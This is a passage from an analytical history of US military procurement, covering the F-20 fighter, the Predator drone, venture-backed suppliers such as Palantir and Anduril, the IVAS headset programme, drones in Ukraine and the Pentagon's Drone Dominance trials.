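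Northrop's market depended on American export policy. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter banned the development of aircraft solely for export, and the next year he vetoed a sale of the new fighter to Taiwan. On 4 January 1980 his administration announced an exception that let companies develop an export fighter better than the F-5 but less capable than the F-16 (Blose, *US Arms Transfer Policy and the F-X*). The government would not pay for it. Northrop accepted this because the same policy kept the F-16 away from many of its likely customers.

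Ronald Reagan removed this protection in July 1981, when he allowed sales of the best American fighters case by case. Pakistan, Venezuela and South Korea soon got permission to buy F-16s. The first F-20 left the factory on schedule in August 1982, but by then its market had largely disappeared. Taiwan still wanted it, but Reagan refused the sale, probably to avoid offending China.

Northrop responded by adding a better radar, more engine power and more fuel, so that an aircraft designed as a cheaper alternative to the F-16 could compete with it directly. It also published impressive figures for reliability:

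| | F-20 | F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Average flight hours between failures | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Hours of maintenance per flight hour | 15.1 | 33.9 |
| Source of the figures | About 1,500 flights by three aircraft | Years of service in operational squadrons |

Martin and Schmidt considered the reliability comparison between the F-20 and the F-16 essentially meaningless. Northrop's hand-picked mechanics looked after the F-20s, which flew mostly from a desert base and never in bad weather. An F-16 squadron had to fly when it was needed, and some of its mechanics were straight out of training. Air Force officers called the F-20s "pampered", and Northrop lost credibility by repeating the figures. The F-20 may have been more reliable, but nobody could tell from these flights.

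Northrop also lost two of its three F-20s in crashes. In October 1984 Darrell Cornell died in South Korea when his aircraft stalled upside down at low altitude near the end of a demonstration. In May 1985 Dave Barnes died in Canada while practising for the Paris Air Show, probably after losing consciousness in a hard turn. Investigators found no fault in either aircraft, so the crashes were little evidence against the F-20's design, but they made it look dangerous to potential buyers.

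By then Northrop needed the US Air Force as a customer. Foreign governments wanted the aircraft that American pilots flew, partly for prestige and partly because they could count on spare parts. Jordan, for example, would buy F-20s only if the US Air Force or another large customer did. In April 1985 Northrop offered the Air Force 396 F-20s at a fixed price of $15 million each, including support. The company said this would save $5.7 billion, as the Los Angeles Times' *Northrop in New Bid to Sell F-20 Jets* reported. General Dynamics, which had been charging $18 million for the F-16, responded by offering a simpler version at $13.5 million.

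Northrop's prices for the F-20 were harder to defend because it had paid for the development itself. The Air Force usually paid for development separately, so it expected a price based on the cost of production, which falls as a factory builds more aircraft. Northrop had to recover its earlier spending from each sale. It eventually spent about $1.2 billion, or $800,000 per aircraft if it sold the 1,500 it had hoped for, but about $3 million per aircraft if it sold 396. Adding this to the price looked like profiteering to Air Force officials, and the two sides took years to agree on a pricing method.

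The Air Force also had a direct interest in F-16 exports, since it recovered $745,000 of its development costs from each sale. Northrop complained that officials did not present the F-20 fairly to foreign governments. The officials replied that Northrop had too little test data to present. Both complaints are plausible, and neither side had much reason to resolve them.

Congress ordered a competition for 270 air-defence fighters, but in October 1986 the Air Force chose to modify F-16s it already owned. Northrop cancelled the F-20 at the end of the year without having sold one. Martin and Schmidt blame the F-20's failure mainly on the change in export policy. Northrop's other government work kept it profitable, and the armed forces got cheaper F-16s as a result of the competition.

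### Amber and the GNAT-750

The Predator began with Abraham Karem, an aeronautical engineer who had emigrated from Israel and built an early drone in his California garage. DARPA and the Navy paid his company, Leading Systems, to develop a drone called Amber. According to DARPA's *UAVs*, Amber stayed in the air for more than 38 hours in 1988. It had little support in the armed forces, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1990, AirVectors reports. Leading Systems was heading for bankruptcy.

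The company had also started work on the GNAT-750, a simpler export version that Turkey had shown interest in, according to a book passage in Isegoria's *Few would call the Predator a design classic*. General Atomics, a private company owned by the brothers Neal and Linden Blue, bought the business, hired Karem and continued developing the GNAT-750 with its own money while the Pentagon was not buying it. Public money had already paid to prove that a small drone could stay up for more than a day, and General Atomics took a much smaller risk than Northrop had.

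In 1993 the CIA needed to watch parts of Bosnia for hours at a time, which satellites could not do. Its new director, James Woolsey, already knew Karem. Frank Strickland, a CIA officer who worked on the project, tells the story in *The Early Evolution of the Predator Drone*. At a meeting with Woolsey, the Pentagon's drone office said it would need more than a year and at least $100 million. A CIA engineer, whom Strickland calls Jane, stayed behind afterwards and told Woolsey her team could do it much faster with the GNAT-750. Her manager opposed the idea. The CIA bought two, lost one in testing to a software fault, replaced it and had the system over Bosnia within months.

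From his office near Washington, Woolsey could watch people crossing a bridge in Mostar. But FAS points out that the drone sent its pictures through a manned aircraft that could stay in position for only about two hours. A full day of video would have needed twelve relay flights. Strickland, who admired the project, concedes that the intelligence it produced was modest.

### The Predator gets users, then missiles

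The Pentagon now wanted a larger version that could send pictures by satellite. In July 1993 a senior official, John Deutch, asked for a drone that could fly 500 miles, stay over a target for 24 hours and carry 400 to 500 pounds of sensors. He wrote this requirement after the GNAT-750 had shown what was possible. General Atomics won the contract and flew the first Predator in July 1994.

The contract was part of a new kind of programme, the Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration. Military users try prototypes in realistic conditions and may then buy more, keep the leftover prototypes or reject the idea, as GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* explains. The Predator's users tried it in Bosnia. In January 1997 the Army's vice chief of staff called its support there "less than satisfactory", according to the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014). The aircraft was too often on the ground,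 and the Air Force had crashed one within a month of taking over the flying.

The Predator survived because Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, wanted it. Fogleman had flown in support of reconnaissance jets in Vietnam and was worried that the service was retiring the last of them. He also did not want the Army to control drones. In 1998 the Predator became the first of these demonstrations to move into the regular purchasing system. *Predator Acquisition Program Transition From Rapid To Standard Processes* (Robotham, 2012) examines that change.

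The formal requirements still did not keep up with changes to the aircraft. During the Kosovo war of 1999, controllers could see Serbian vehicles on the Predator's video but struggled to describe their positions to pilots. An Air Force office called Big Safari, which was exempt from most purchasing rules, took about three weeks to fit and fly a laser that could mark targets for bombs. After the war, the Air Force removed the lasers because they were not an official requirement. Whittle (2011), in *Predator's Big Safari*, reports that General John Jumper, who had suggested the laser, was furious when he found out.

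Jumper, who now ran Air Combat Command, decided to arm the drone. General Atomics had expected this and had built wings with attachment points that could carry weapons. In July 2000 an Air Force colonel offered Jumper a choice between a risky three-month project and a safer nine-month one. Jumper took Thomas Cassidy, who ran General Atomics' aircraft company, into his office, where Cassidy promised to do it in two months for $2 million. Jumper agreed. The first live missile shot came seven months later. Much of the delay was due to lawyers, who had to decide, among other things, whether an armed drone counted as a cruise missile banned by a treaty with the Soviet Union.

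The tests went beyond checking Cassidy's promise. In February 2001 the Predator hit a tank with a Hellfire, an anti-tank missile. The CIA wanted to use the weapon against Osama bin Laden, so it paid for a copy of a building in his Afghan compound. The missiles went through the wall and buried themselves in the ground, and were unlikely to kill anyone not very close. Big Safari began asking the Army how to make them deadlier to people.

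| Date | The aircraft | Requirements and doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Flies over Bosnia | No formal requirements document |
| 1998 | Air Force takes full control | Air Force begins writing one |
| May 2000 | Carries only cameras | Jumper's command gives it the job of finding targets and announces plans to arm it |
| February 2001 | Fires its first missiles in flight | No agreed tactics for using them |
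| July 2001 | More missile tests | Air Force tells Congress it needs $2.275 million, partly to develop tactics |
| October 2001 | Fires at a target in Afghanistan | Crews have worked on tactics only since that summer |

Even the July 2001 request is weaker evidence of doctrine than it looks, because the National Security Archive says its real purpose was to get armed Predators ready for a possible attack on bin Laden. In the first strike, on 7 October, the missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, but missed the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, whom the crew had been following. That same year the Pentagon's independent test office judged the unarmed Predator neither effective nor suitable for operations, mainly because it was unreliable and limited in bad weather. The war increased demand for it anyway. The Air Force made wider plans for drones later in the decade, and set up a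 separate career for drone pilots only around 2010.

### What the companies' money changed

Northrop's shareholders and subcontractors paid the $1.2 billion cost of the F-20. Taxpayers, meanwhile, paid the same amount for Aquila, a drone that the Army spent 14 years on and that never flew properly. Private funding clearly protects the public if a weapon finds no buyer, but it gives much less protection once a force adopts the weapon. When the M16 jammed, soldiers suffered the consequences, while Colt still had its orders.

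Northrop paid for the F-20, so it also controlled the early tests, but this helped the company little because the Air Force did not believe the results. The buyer's tests were not always better, as the arguments over the AR-15 show. The Predator's users in Bosnia probably gave the Pentagon its most useful evidence, because they flew the aircraft in real weather and had no reason to hide their complaints.

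The AR-15 and the Predator had powerful supporters inside the government, but the F-20 did not. Senior backing got LeMay's guards a new rifle and saved the Predator after a bad start, much as Rosen's theory of innovation would predict. It is hard to say how much similar support would have helped Northrop, though. The Air Force already liked the F-16, had paid to develop it and earned money when other countries bought it, so an Air Force general who wanted the F-20 would have had to argue for fewer F-16s.

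## Venture-funded suppliers and the purchasing rules they contested, 2001–2026

Northrop survived the failure of the F-20 because it had other government work. Palantir, a data-analysis company founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Anduril, which has made drones and surveillance systems since 2017, had no such work to fall back on when they began. Their venture capital backers wanted very large returns within about ten years. Both companies developed products before selling them to the government, and both pressed the Pentagon to change how it buys.

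### Ten-year funds and twelve-year programmes

A venture fund collects money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy people and buys shares in young companies that are too risky for a bank loan. Most of these companies disappoint. *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (Schwarz, 2025) reports that about 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns, and that most funds aim to multiply their investors' money three to five times. If a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies and 19 fail completely, the last one must return $600 million, 60 times the investment, for the fund to triple its money. A solid contractor that doubles in value over a decade does little to help such a fund reach its target.

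A start-up usually has to raise money every 12 to 18 months, each time at a higher valuation. The Pentagon often took 18 to 24 months just to finalise a contract, so a company could need new money before its first order arrived. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts the expected wait for a first usable version at more than 12 years for major weapon programmes, which is longer than the life of a typical venture fund.

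A start-up that waits for an agency to issue a requirement may run out of money. If it builds first, it has something to show investors at each funding round, and it can offer the same product to several agencies. Anduril's early surveillance towers on the Mexican border combined ordinary cameras and sensors with the company's own software, Lattice, which detects and tracks people and alerts border agents. Anduril later used Lattice in drones and sold it to the Space Force to combine surveillance data.

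Officials had their own reason to look beyond the traditional contractors. Matthew Shortal of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying from technology companies, said that in 2025 the five largest defence contractors put $11 billion into research and development, while venture investors put in $49 billion and the five biggest technology companies $293 billion, according to JNS's *Military innovation largely driven by startups, Pentagon official tells Tel Aviv audience*. The comparison is loose, since much of the technology companies' research was for civilian products, but the Pentagon could benefit from that research only by buying from those companies.

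### Palantir against the Army

Palantir's founders wanted to adapt PayPal's anti-fraud software to search for terrorists. They developed their main intelligence product, Gotham, between 2004 and 2009 with help from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund. Gotham combines data from many sources so that analysts can search it, share it and display it on a map.

The US Army was already paying other contractors to develop DCGS-A, a system for the same job. Palantir's *Complaint* (2016) says the Army had spent 15 years and about $6 billion on it. Army units in Afghanistan saw special forces using Gotham and asked for it too. In 2012 an officer working against roadside bombs wrote that DCGS-A was more of a frustration than a help, while "Palantir actually works." By 2015 the Army had received 28 requests for Palantir's software.

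A company suing a customer can be expected to quote its most satisfied users, but these officers had nothing to sell and were using the software in a war. Their requests are good evidence that Gotham was better than what they had, though weaker evidence that it could do everything DCGS-A was meant to do across the Army.

In December 2015 the Army invited bids to develop the next version of DCGS-A. The Army planned to reimburse the developer's costs, which required a kind of accounting that Palantir did not do because it sold finished software at a fixed price. Palantir took the Army to court, unlike Colt, which had once bypassed the Army's ordnance corps by selling rifles to the Air Force.

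A 1994 law required agencies to find out whether a commercial product could meet their needs before paying for a new one. In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2016), Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled that the Army had not done this. The evidence included a study the Army commissioned in 2014, which suggested building the system around a commercial product, and an internal Army paper from January 2015, which named Palantir as a possible supplier. The government argued that a delay would deprive troops of a system they badly needed. Horn replied that the Army expected years of development anyway and might get a commercial product sooner. She barred the Army from awarding the contract until it complied with the law.

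An appeals court upheld the injunction in September 2018. The ruling required the Army to consider commercial products seriously, but not to buy Palantir's software, Federal News Network reported. The judges reviewed whether the Army had properly considered such products and did not compare the two systems' performance. By then the Army had switched to a series of smaller upgrades. Palantir later won a DCGS contract worth $823 million, according to Schwarz, and told investors in 2020 that its court victory was changing purchasing across the federal government.

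### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its drones and satellites collected more footage than people could watch. Contractors developed software to pick out people and objects of interest. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, lists Google and Palantir among the companies involved.

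In 2018 several thousand Google employees told the company in a signed letter that it should stay out of "the business of war", and some resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Google could give up the work easily because it earned nearly all its money elsewhere, but the project continued without it. Google gradually returned to military work. In 2022 it shared a military cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and in 2025 it dropped its pledge against AI for weapons.

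Maven grew from a tool for sorting pictures into a system that also draws on phone locations, social media and radar. Palantir's Maven Smart System displays this information for commanders and helps them choose targets. The Pentagon planned to spend nearly $1.3 billion on it through 2029, almost three times what it had budgeted in 2024. By March 2026 every regional command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

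That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own funding. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that they had until the end of September to do so. As with the Predator, commanders were relying on the system before its funding was settled.

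In 2025 the Army also merged its 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army may spend much less, but the full amount would average $1 billion a year, slightly more than the $903 million Palantir earned from all its defence contracts in fiscal 2025. The agreement covers Maven licences and Titan, a system that turns battlefield data into intelligence for soldiers. Toh and Ayoub note that two of Palantir's competitors, the start-ups Saildrone and Shield AI, also depend on its technology for key components.

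### Contracts outside the usual rules

An other transaction agreement lets an agency and a company negotiate their own terms instead of following the standard federal purchasing rules. Congress created these agreements for the Pentagon in 1989, as an experiment to attract universities and other organisations that did not normally work for it. The company can skip much of the usual paperwork on its costs and keep more of the rights to technology the government pays it to develop. The Pentagon can order production without a second competition if it held one for the prototype and the prototype succeeds.

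Annual spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Most of the money has gone to traditional contractors, partly because the law defines "nontraditional" companies so broadly that traditional contractors often qualify.

The rules for commercial products also exempt sellers from disclosing their costs, because competition for ordinary customers is supposed to keep prices down. Such an exemption would have spared Northrop its pricing dispute over the F-20. But in the 1990s Congress extended it to products "of a type" that civilians use, even if a company developed them mainly for the military. The Pentagon has applied it to Maven licences and Anduril's sea drones. Few civilian customers need software that handles secret data, so commercial prices are a poor guide to what the Pentagon should pay. Toh and Ayoub report that Honeywell doubled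 the price of an engine for the Chinook helicopter after officials classified it as commercial.

Supporters of looser rules say disclosing costs is expensive and discourages new companies from bidding. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to use other transaction agreements, or a similar route for commercial products, as the default way to buy software.

Buying quickly is less risky if someone tests a product before large orders begin. But when Hegseth cut the independent test office, he also ended all its contractor support. Checks on AI were already weak. In 2022 a DIU review found that companies often left basic details of their algorithms off the forms meant to show responsible design. The Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

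Anduril's own products show why testing matters. During a Navy exercise off California, crews struggled to coordinate drone boats that ran on Lattice, and the Navy stopped for a safety review. Anduril said it later fixed the problem, which lay in connecting its software with another company's. It also acknowledged the value of finding faults "in controlled settings rather than in the field."

### Ten thousand headsets

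The Army's most expensive case of buying before testing involved Microsoft, which had no need of venture capital. In November 2018 the Army gave it an other transaction agreement to develop the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a combat version of Microsoft's HoloLens headset. IVAS was supposed to help soldiers see in the dark, navigate and aim, with maps and other information laid over their view. In 2021, when the Army moved from prototypes to production, it agreed to the full deal, worth up to $22 billion over ten years, though the Congressional Research Service dates that figure to 2018.

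Testers had already found faults during a trial with soldiers in late 2019. The Army told Janes that it had fixed most of them or would do so before issuing the headset. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army had never defined how much soldiers needed to like the headset for it to count as a success. As a result, the inspector general said, the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a headset that soldiers might not want to use.

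The Congressional Research Service, in *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026), traces what the Army bought:

| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Army bought 5,000 in 2022; users reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea |
| 1.1 | Army bought 5,000 in 2023, with a better low-light sensor |
| 1.2 | Redesigned display; Army ended production plans in 2025 |

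The Army did not run an operational test of version 1.1 of its IVAS goggles, according to GAO findings reported in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (Army Times, 2026). Version 1.2 still performed poorly in low light and put too much weight on the helmet. Soldiers found IVAS less useful than the equipment they already had. The programme cost about $1.8 billion, and nearly 10,000 headsets are now going into storage.

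The Army was free to stop and did so after spending about 8% of the $22 billion. It could have saved much of what it spent by trying a few hundred headsets under field conditions before ordering thousands. In 1907 it had refused to pay the Wrights until their machine flew for an hour with a passenger. It had no comparable standard for IVAS under which poor reactions from soldiers would count as failure.

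Microsoft transferred the contract to Anduril in April 2025 with the Army's approval. The Army then started a successor programme and hired Anduril, for $159 million, and the start-up Rivet, for $195 million, to build prototypes over 18 months. Anduril advertises "superhero-like abilities" for soldiers. This time the Army plans to collect soldiers' opinions throughout development, which GAO considers an improvement.

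### Awards for ideas nobody requested

When Doug Beck ran DIU, he explained his objection to written requirements with a saying often attributed to Henry Ford, that customers, if asked what they wanted, would have said "faster horses". Howell, Rathje and colleagues tested the idea in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2024), using the US Air Force's research awards for small companies.

From May 2018, the Air Force ran conventional and open competitions at the same time. In the conventional ones, it specified what it wanted, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In the open ones, a company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need. Several officials scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force funded the best ones until the money ran out.

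A company that only just won an award should be very similar to one that only just lost, so a later gap between them is probably due to the award. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because the winners were probably better companies to begin with. The main analysis therefore gives more weight to companies near the cutoff. It covers 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before, and follows them until January 2023.

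Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting a defence contract outside the small-business programme by 11.4 percentage points. The average chance across the whole sample was about 17%. An open award also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards were worth three times as much, at $150,000 each, but had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. They seemed to make a company more likely to win further small-business awards, though the evidence for this is weaker.

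Open competitions attracted younger companies, which might have done better anyway. But even among 507 companies that had tried the conventional route before applying to an open competition, winning an open award raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points. A likely explanation is that even a small award lets a company show investors that the military is interested.

The estimates are imprecise, though the difference between the two kinds of award is fairly convincing. The researchers were also close to the programme: Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell had an unpaid government position for the study. A bigger limitation is that they describe a later contract as "technology adoption", when it could be for a different product and does not show that troops used the product or that it worked. The study supports spending $50,000 to explore an unexpected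 idea, but not ordering 10,000 headsets without a proper field test.

Anduril won one of the open awards in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023. Howell and colleagues call the award Anduril's first contract with the US government, but the company's border work had begun in 2018.

### How large the new suppliers are

Toh and Ayoub worked out how much companies earned from defence contracts in fiscal 2025 and what they spent on lobbying that year. The last column here shows the ratio of the two amounts.

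| Company | Defence revenue | Lobbying | Lobbying per $1,000 of defence revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | $0.15 |
| RTX | $35 billion | $10.6 million | $0.30 |
| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | $1.86 |
| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | $4.87 |

Palantir and Anduril together earned less than 3% of what Lockheed Martin did. But Anduril's defence revenue typically grew by 143% a year between 2016 and 2025, and Palantir's by 54%. Their spending on lobbying has also grown since 2020, roughly doubling at Palantir and tripling at Anduril, though some of Palantir's lobbying was unrelated to defence because it has many civilian customers. The older contractors have other sources of influence, such as factories in many congressional districts. Anduril has begun to spread its factories across several states too.

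In 2026 investors valued Anduril at $60 billion, about 66 times its defence revenue for the previous year. That price makes sense only if governments buy far more from the company, so the investors who paid it have a strong interest in how fast the Pentagon spends.

People from these companies now also hold government positions. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army in September 2025, responsible for its purchasing strategy. He promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most matters affecting the company. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, joined the Army Reserve as a lieutenant colonel, along with executives from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. They advise on AI but, according to the Army, have no part in its contracts. That prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but an adviser could still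 help his employer by persuading the Army to use more AI.

### The price of speed and the price of delay

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues that venture capital is changing both what armed forces buy and what they consider acceptable. Start-ups need to convince investors that a huge market is coming, so they have reason to exaggerate the danger of war and their products' ability to win it. Investors can profit even if the war never happens, because they may sell their shares first. Schwarz also finds Silicon Valley's tolerance of failure in official language. A 2022 Pentagon guide to prototyping recommends failing fast and cheaply, and Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said that "moving fast and breaking things" was necessary to win wars, as long as nobody violated the law or the Constitution.

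A strong objection to applying a venture fund's attitude to risk to weapons is that a faulty targeting system can kill people who had no say in buying it, while a failed taxi app mainly costs its investors money. The evidence that investors caused the change in military attitudes is weaker. Schwarz relies mostly on public statements, lobbying and changes in policy, and officials had other reasons to want faster purchasing, including the war in Ukraine and the poor record of the existing system.

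That record is very bad. In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled a new control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion. GAO points out that every month of delay leaves troops with older equipment, and that maintaining old ships and aircraft uses money that could replace them. People may also die because a carefully tested weapon arrives ten years late.

GAO, however, recommends more and earlier testing with users. The successful companies it studied reconsider each product at least every six months and make their largest investments only after testing a basic version. IVAS would have benefited from this approach. A faster contract also does not guarantee that a weapon will arrive sooner. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programmes on the Pentagon's rapid routes were running late because they had started with technology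 that was not ready.

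## Battlefield use as sales evidence, and competitive trials, 2022–2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 let drone and software companies test their products against an enemy trying hard to counter them. Palantir supplied software to the Ukrainian government for free, and Clearview AI offered free use of its facial-recognition tool within weeks of the invasion. Other companies sent prototype drones.

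In return, they hoped to learn from front-line units what had gone wrong, collect flight data for improving the software, and be able to call their products "battle-tested" when approaching other buyers. Contractors often asked Ukrainian units to try their equipment, according to Espreso's summary of reporting by Defense One.

### American drones under jamming

Most small drones rely on a radio link to the pilot and on satellite navigation. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise, and a spoofer replaces the navigation signal with a false one. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that tens of thousands of jammers are deployed along the front.

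Most small drones from American start-ups performed badly in Ukraine, and their makers lost the sales advantage they had expected from combat. Those made by Skydio, a Californian company, kept going off course and getting lost, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *US worried its drones failed to turn tide in Ukraine* (2024), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said American drones of every class had a reputation in Ukraine that "they don't work as well as other systems", The Kyiv Independent reported. This is good evidence because Bry had a commercial reason to say the opposite. Skydio then designed a new drone.

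The record of Anduril's Altius attack drone is harder to judge. The company sent about 100 to Ukraine in 2023, according to DroneXL (2025). Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024 because they lost communication and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Anduril says they hit a significant number of Russian targets. Its spokeswoman told Reuters, in a report carried by LexisNexis, that the failures Reuters had documented were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours.

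Both accounts could be true, since an unreliable drone will still hit many targets if enough of them fly. Flight hours do not measure hits. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract to send more Altius drones to Ukraine's navy for use in the Black Sea, not on the land front, so at least one government still wanted them.

Ukraine's own manufacturers supplied 96% of the million drones that went to the front in 2024, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister. Most were cheap, short-range drones, so the figure is better evidence of who could build in quantity than of whose drones worked best.

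### Changing the design at the front

Some foreign companies did well in Ukraine, mostly by changing their products quickly. Neros, a Californian start-up founded by two drone racers, delivered its first Archer prototypes there in September 2023 and revised them after each round of complaints. Renegade, founded by two Danish special forces veterans, updated its Nightmare drone within days of hearing from operators and had delivered 10,000 by February 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* describes both.

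One version of the Shrike drone, made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall, uses optical fibre instead of radio. The drone unwinds up to 20 kilometres of fibre behind it, which carries the pilot's commands out and the video back. This leaves no radio signal for an enemy to jam or detect, but the drone has to carry the cable.

A venture of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, developed Merops, a drone that intercepts other drones, for Ukrainian forces. In March 2026 the US military rushed it to the Middle East after Iranian strikes on American bases. Schmidt's company, Perennial Autonomy, later won a $500 million Pentagon contract for counter-drone technology.

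Combat persuaded some buyers when a successful test had not. In June 2024 Shield AI, an American start-up, flew a drone within 1,000 metres of jammers, and its co-founder Brandon Tseng called the test "wildly successful". But according to GovExec (2024), sceptics in NATO and the United States told him that no drone passed this test, and insisted on a trial against the Russians. Tseng said the drone succeeded there too, and a Ukrainian operator supported his account. The sceptics had doubted Shield AI's success because other companies had failed, much as the US Army had judged the Wrights by Langley's crash.

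Fast changes at the front also make old results less useful. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who visited Odesa in February 2026, said Ukrainians were changing their drones every two weeks. A drone that got past Russian jammers in 2023 may not get past newer ones.

### When the supplier chooses the results

A drone that hits its target on only one mission in ten has a 99.5% chance of at least one hit in 50 missions, which would give its maker a video to publish. A drone that hits on six missions in ten would almost certainly produce one too, so a buyer who sees a single successful strike learns almost nothing about which kind of drone it is. The buyer needs to know how many drones took off and what happened to the others.

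The drone maker AeroVironment objected to being included in the Journal's investigation. Its *Switchblade's Success in Ukraine* (2024) refers to thousands of its systems operating successfully under severe jamming, and to "overwhelming user feedback and demand". The number of drones in use does not give a success rate. User demand is better evidence, especially if the users have tried the alternatives. But it is weaker when another government pays, because a unit that gets drones free may want more even if half of them miss.

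Israeli companies have used the "battle-tested" label for much longer. Antony Loewenstein's book *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023) argues that Israel has tested weapons and surveillance on Palestinians and then used that record to sell them abroad. Critics object, mainly on moral grounds, that people under occupation never agreed to take part in a trial, and that if combat use raises the price of a product, its maker profits from the fighting. Defenders reply that Israel uses these systems to protect itself, and that any sensible buyer would ask how a weapon had performed.

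Israel's arms exports reached a record of nearly $15 billion in 2024, during the war in Gaza, and its defence ministry gave combat performance as a reason. But European countries were also rearming against Russia and might have bought the weapons anyway. The value of combat performance as evidence also depends on the opponent. Israel's air defences have faced thousands of real rockets, which is a demanding test, though the government that reports the interception rate also approves the exports. Drones flown over Gaza have not faced jamming like Russia's. European officers had a similar reason to doubt that the Maxim gun's colonial victories showed how it would perform in a European war.

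### Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to keep pace with China. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that its funding was uncertain and its details vague. Officials picked from systems the services had put forward and named only some of their choices, so outsiders could not easily tell why a product had won. Press reports put deliveries in the hundreds at the August 2025 deadline. A new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, then took over the work.

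### The Drone Dominance trials

The Pentagon's next attempt, the Drone Dominance Program, was much more open. *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (West and Metz, 2026) describes the plan to spend $1.1 billion on small one-way attack drones through four competitions, called Gauntlets, and buy more than 200,000 by January 2028. With each round, the Pentagon would order more drones at lower prices from fewer companies, with the number of winners falling from about 12 to between three and five. It announced quantities and prices in advance, so a company could show investors what it would earn by doing well.

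The Pentagon has since added a round for reusable bombers:

| Round | Place and date | Task | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet 1 | Fort Benning, Georgia, February–March 2026 | Hit fixed targets up to 10 km away and in a built-up area | 25 invited |
| Gauntlet 2 | Fort Carson, Colorado, August 2026 | Hit targets 15 km away and at close quarters, partly at night | 19, after a qualifier with 49 |
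| Gauntlet 2.5 | Camp Grayling, Michigan, November 2026 | Fly reusable bomber drones | 8, after a qualifier with 17 |

In the first round, about 100 soldiers, marines and special operators flew the drones after only two hours of training on each. They scored each drone on how well it performed its missions and whether they would take it to war, programme manager Travis Metz said in the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). The overall score, out of 100, also counted how many drones a company could make. The short training was a good feature because it made it harder for a company to win with an expert crew, as Northrop had tried to do with the F-20's mechanics.

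Skycutter, a British company that entered SkyFall's fibre-optic Shrike, won with 99.3 points. Neros came second with 87.5, and six of the 11 winners scored between 70 and 73. Skycutter's first order was for up to 2,500 drones and Neros's was for 2,400, a much smaller gap than the one between their scores. Ascent, with 70.1 points, got an order for 1,600. The Pentagon was trying to build an industry as well as buy the best drone, so it had a reason to spread the money among several companies.

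Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) attributes Skycutter's score to its resistance to jamming. But the long-range missions took place without jamming, according to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*. Metz told senators that the Georgia forest was very difficult for radio, so the cable probably helped by keeping the video clear among the trees.

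The Shrike's record in Ukraine also has to be read with some care, because the version entered in the programme was different. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) reported that SkyFall and Skycutter redesigned the drone without Chinese parts to meet the programme's rules. The Army's change of powder in the M16 showed how much a new component can matter. The trials at Fort Benning at least tested the version that the Pentagon was going to buy.

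Gauntlet 1 was less strict than the operational tests that American law requires for major weapons. Companies could modify their systems during the event, which impressed Metz, and company pilots flew the optional strikes with live warheads. Only 24% of the drones reached 10 kilometres. The Pentagon still planned to buy 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each.

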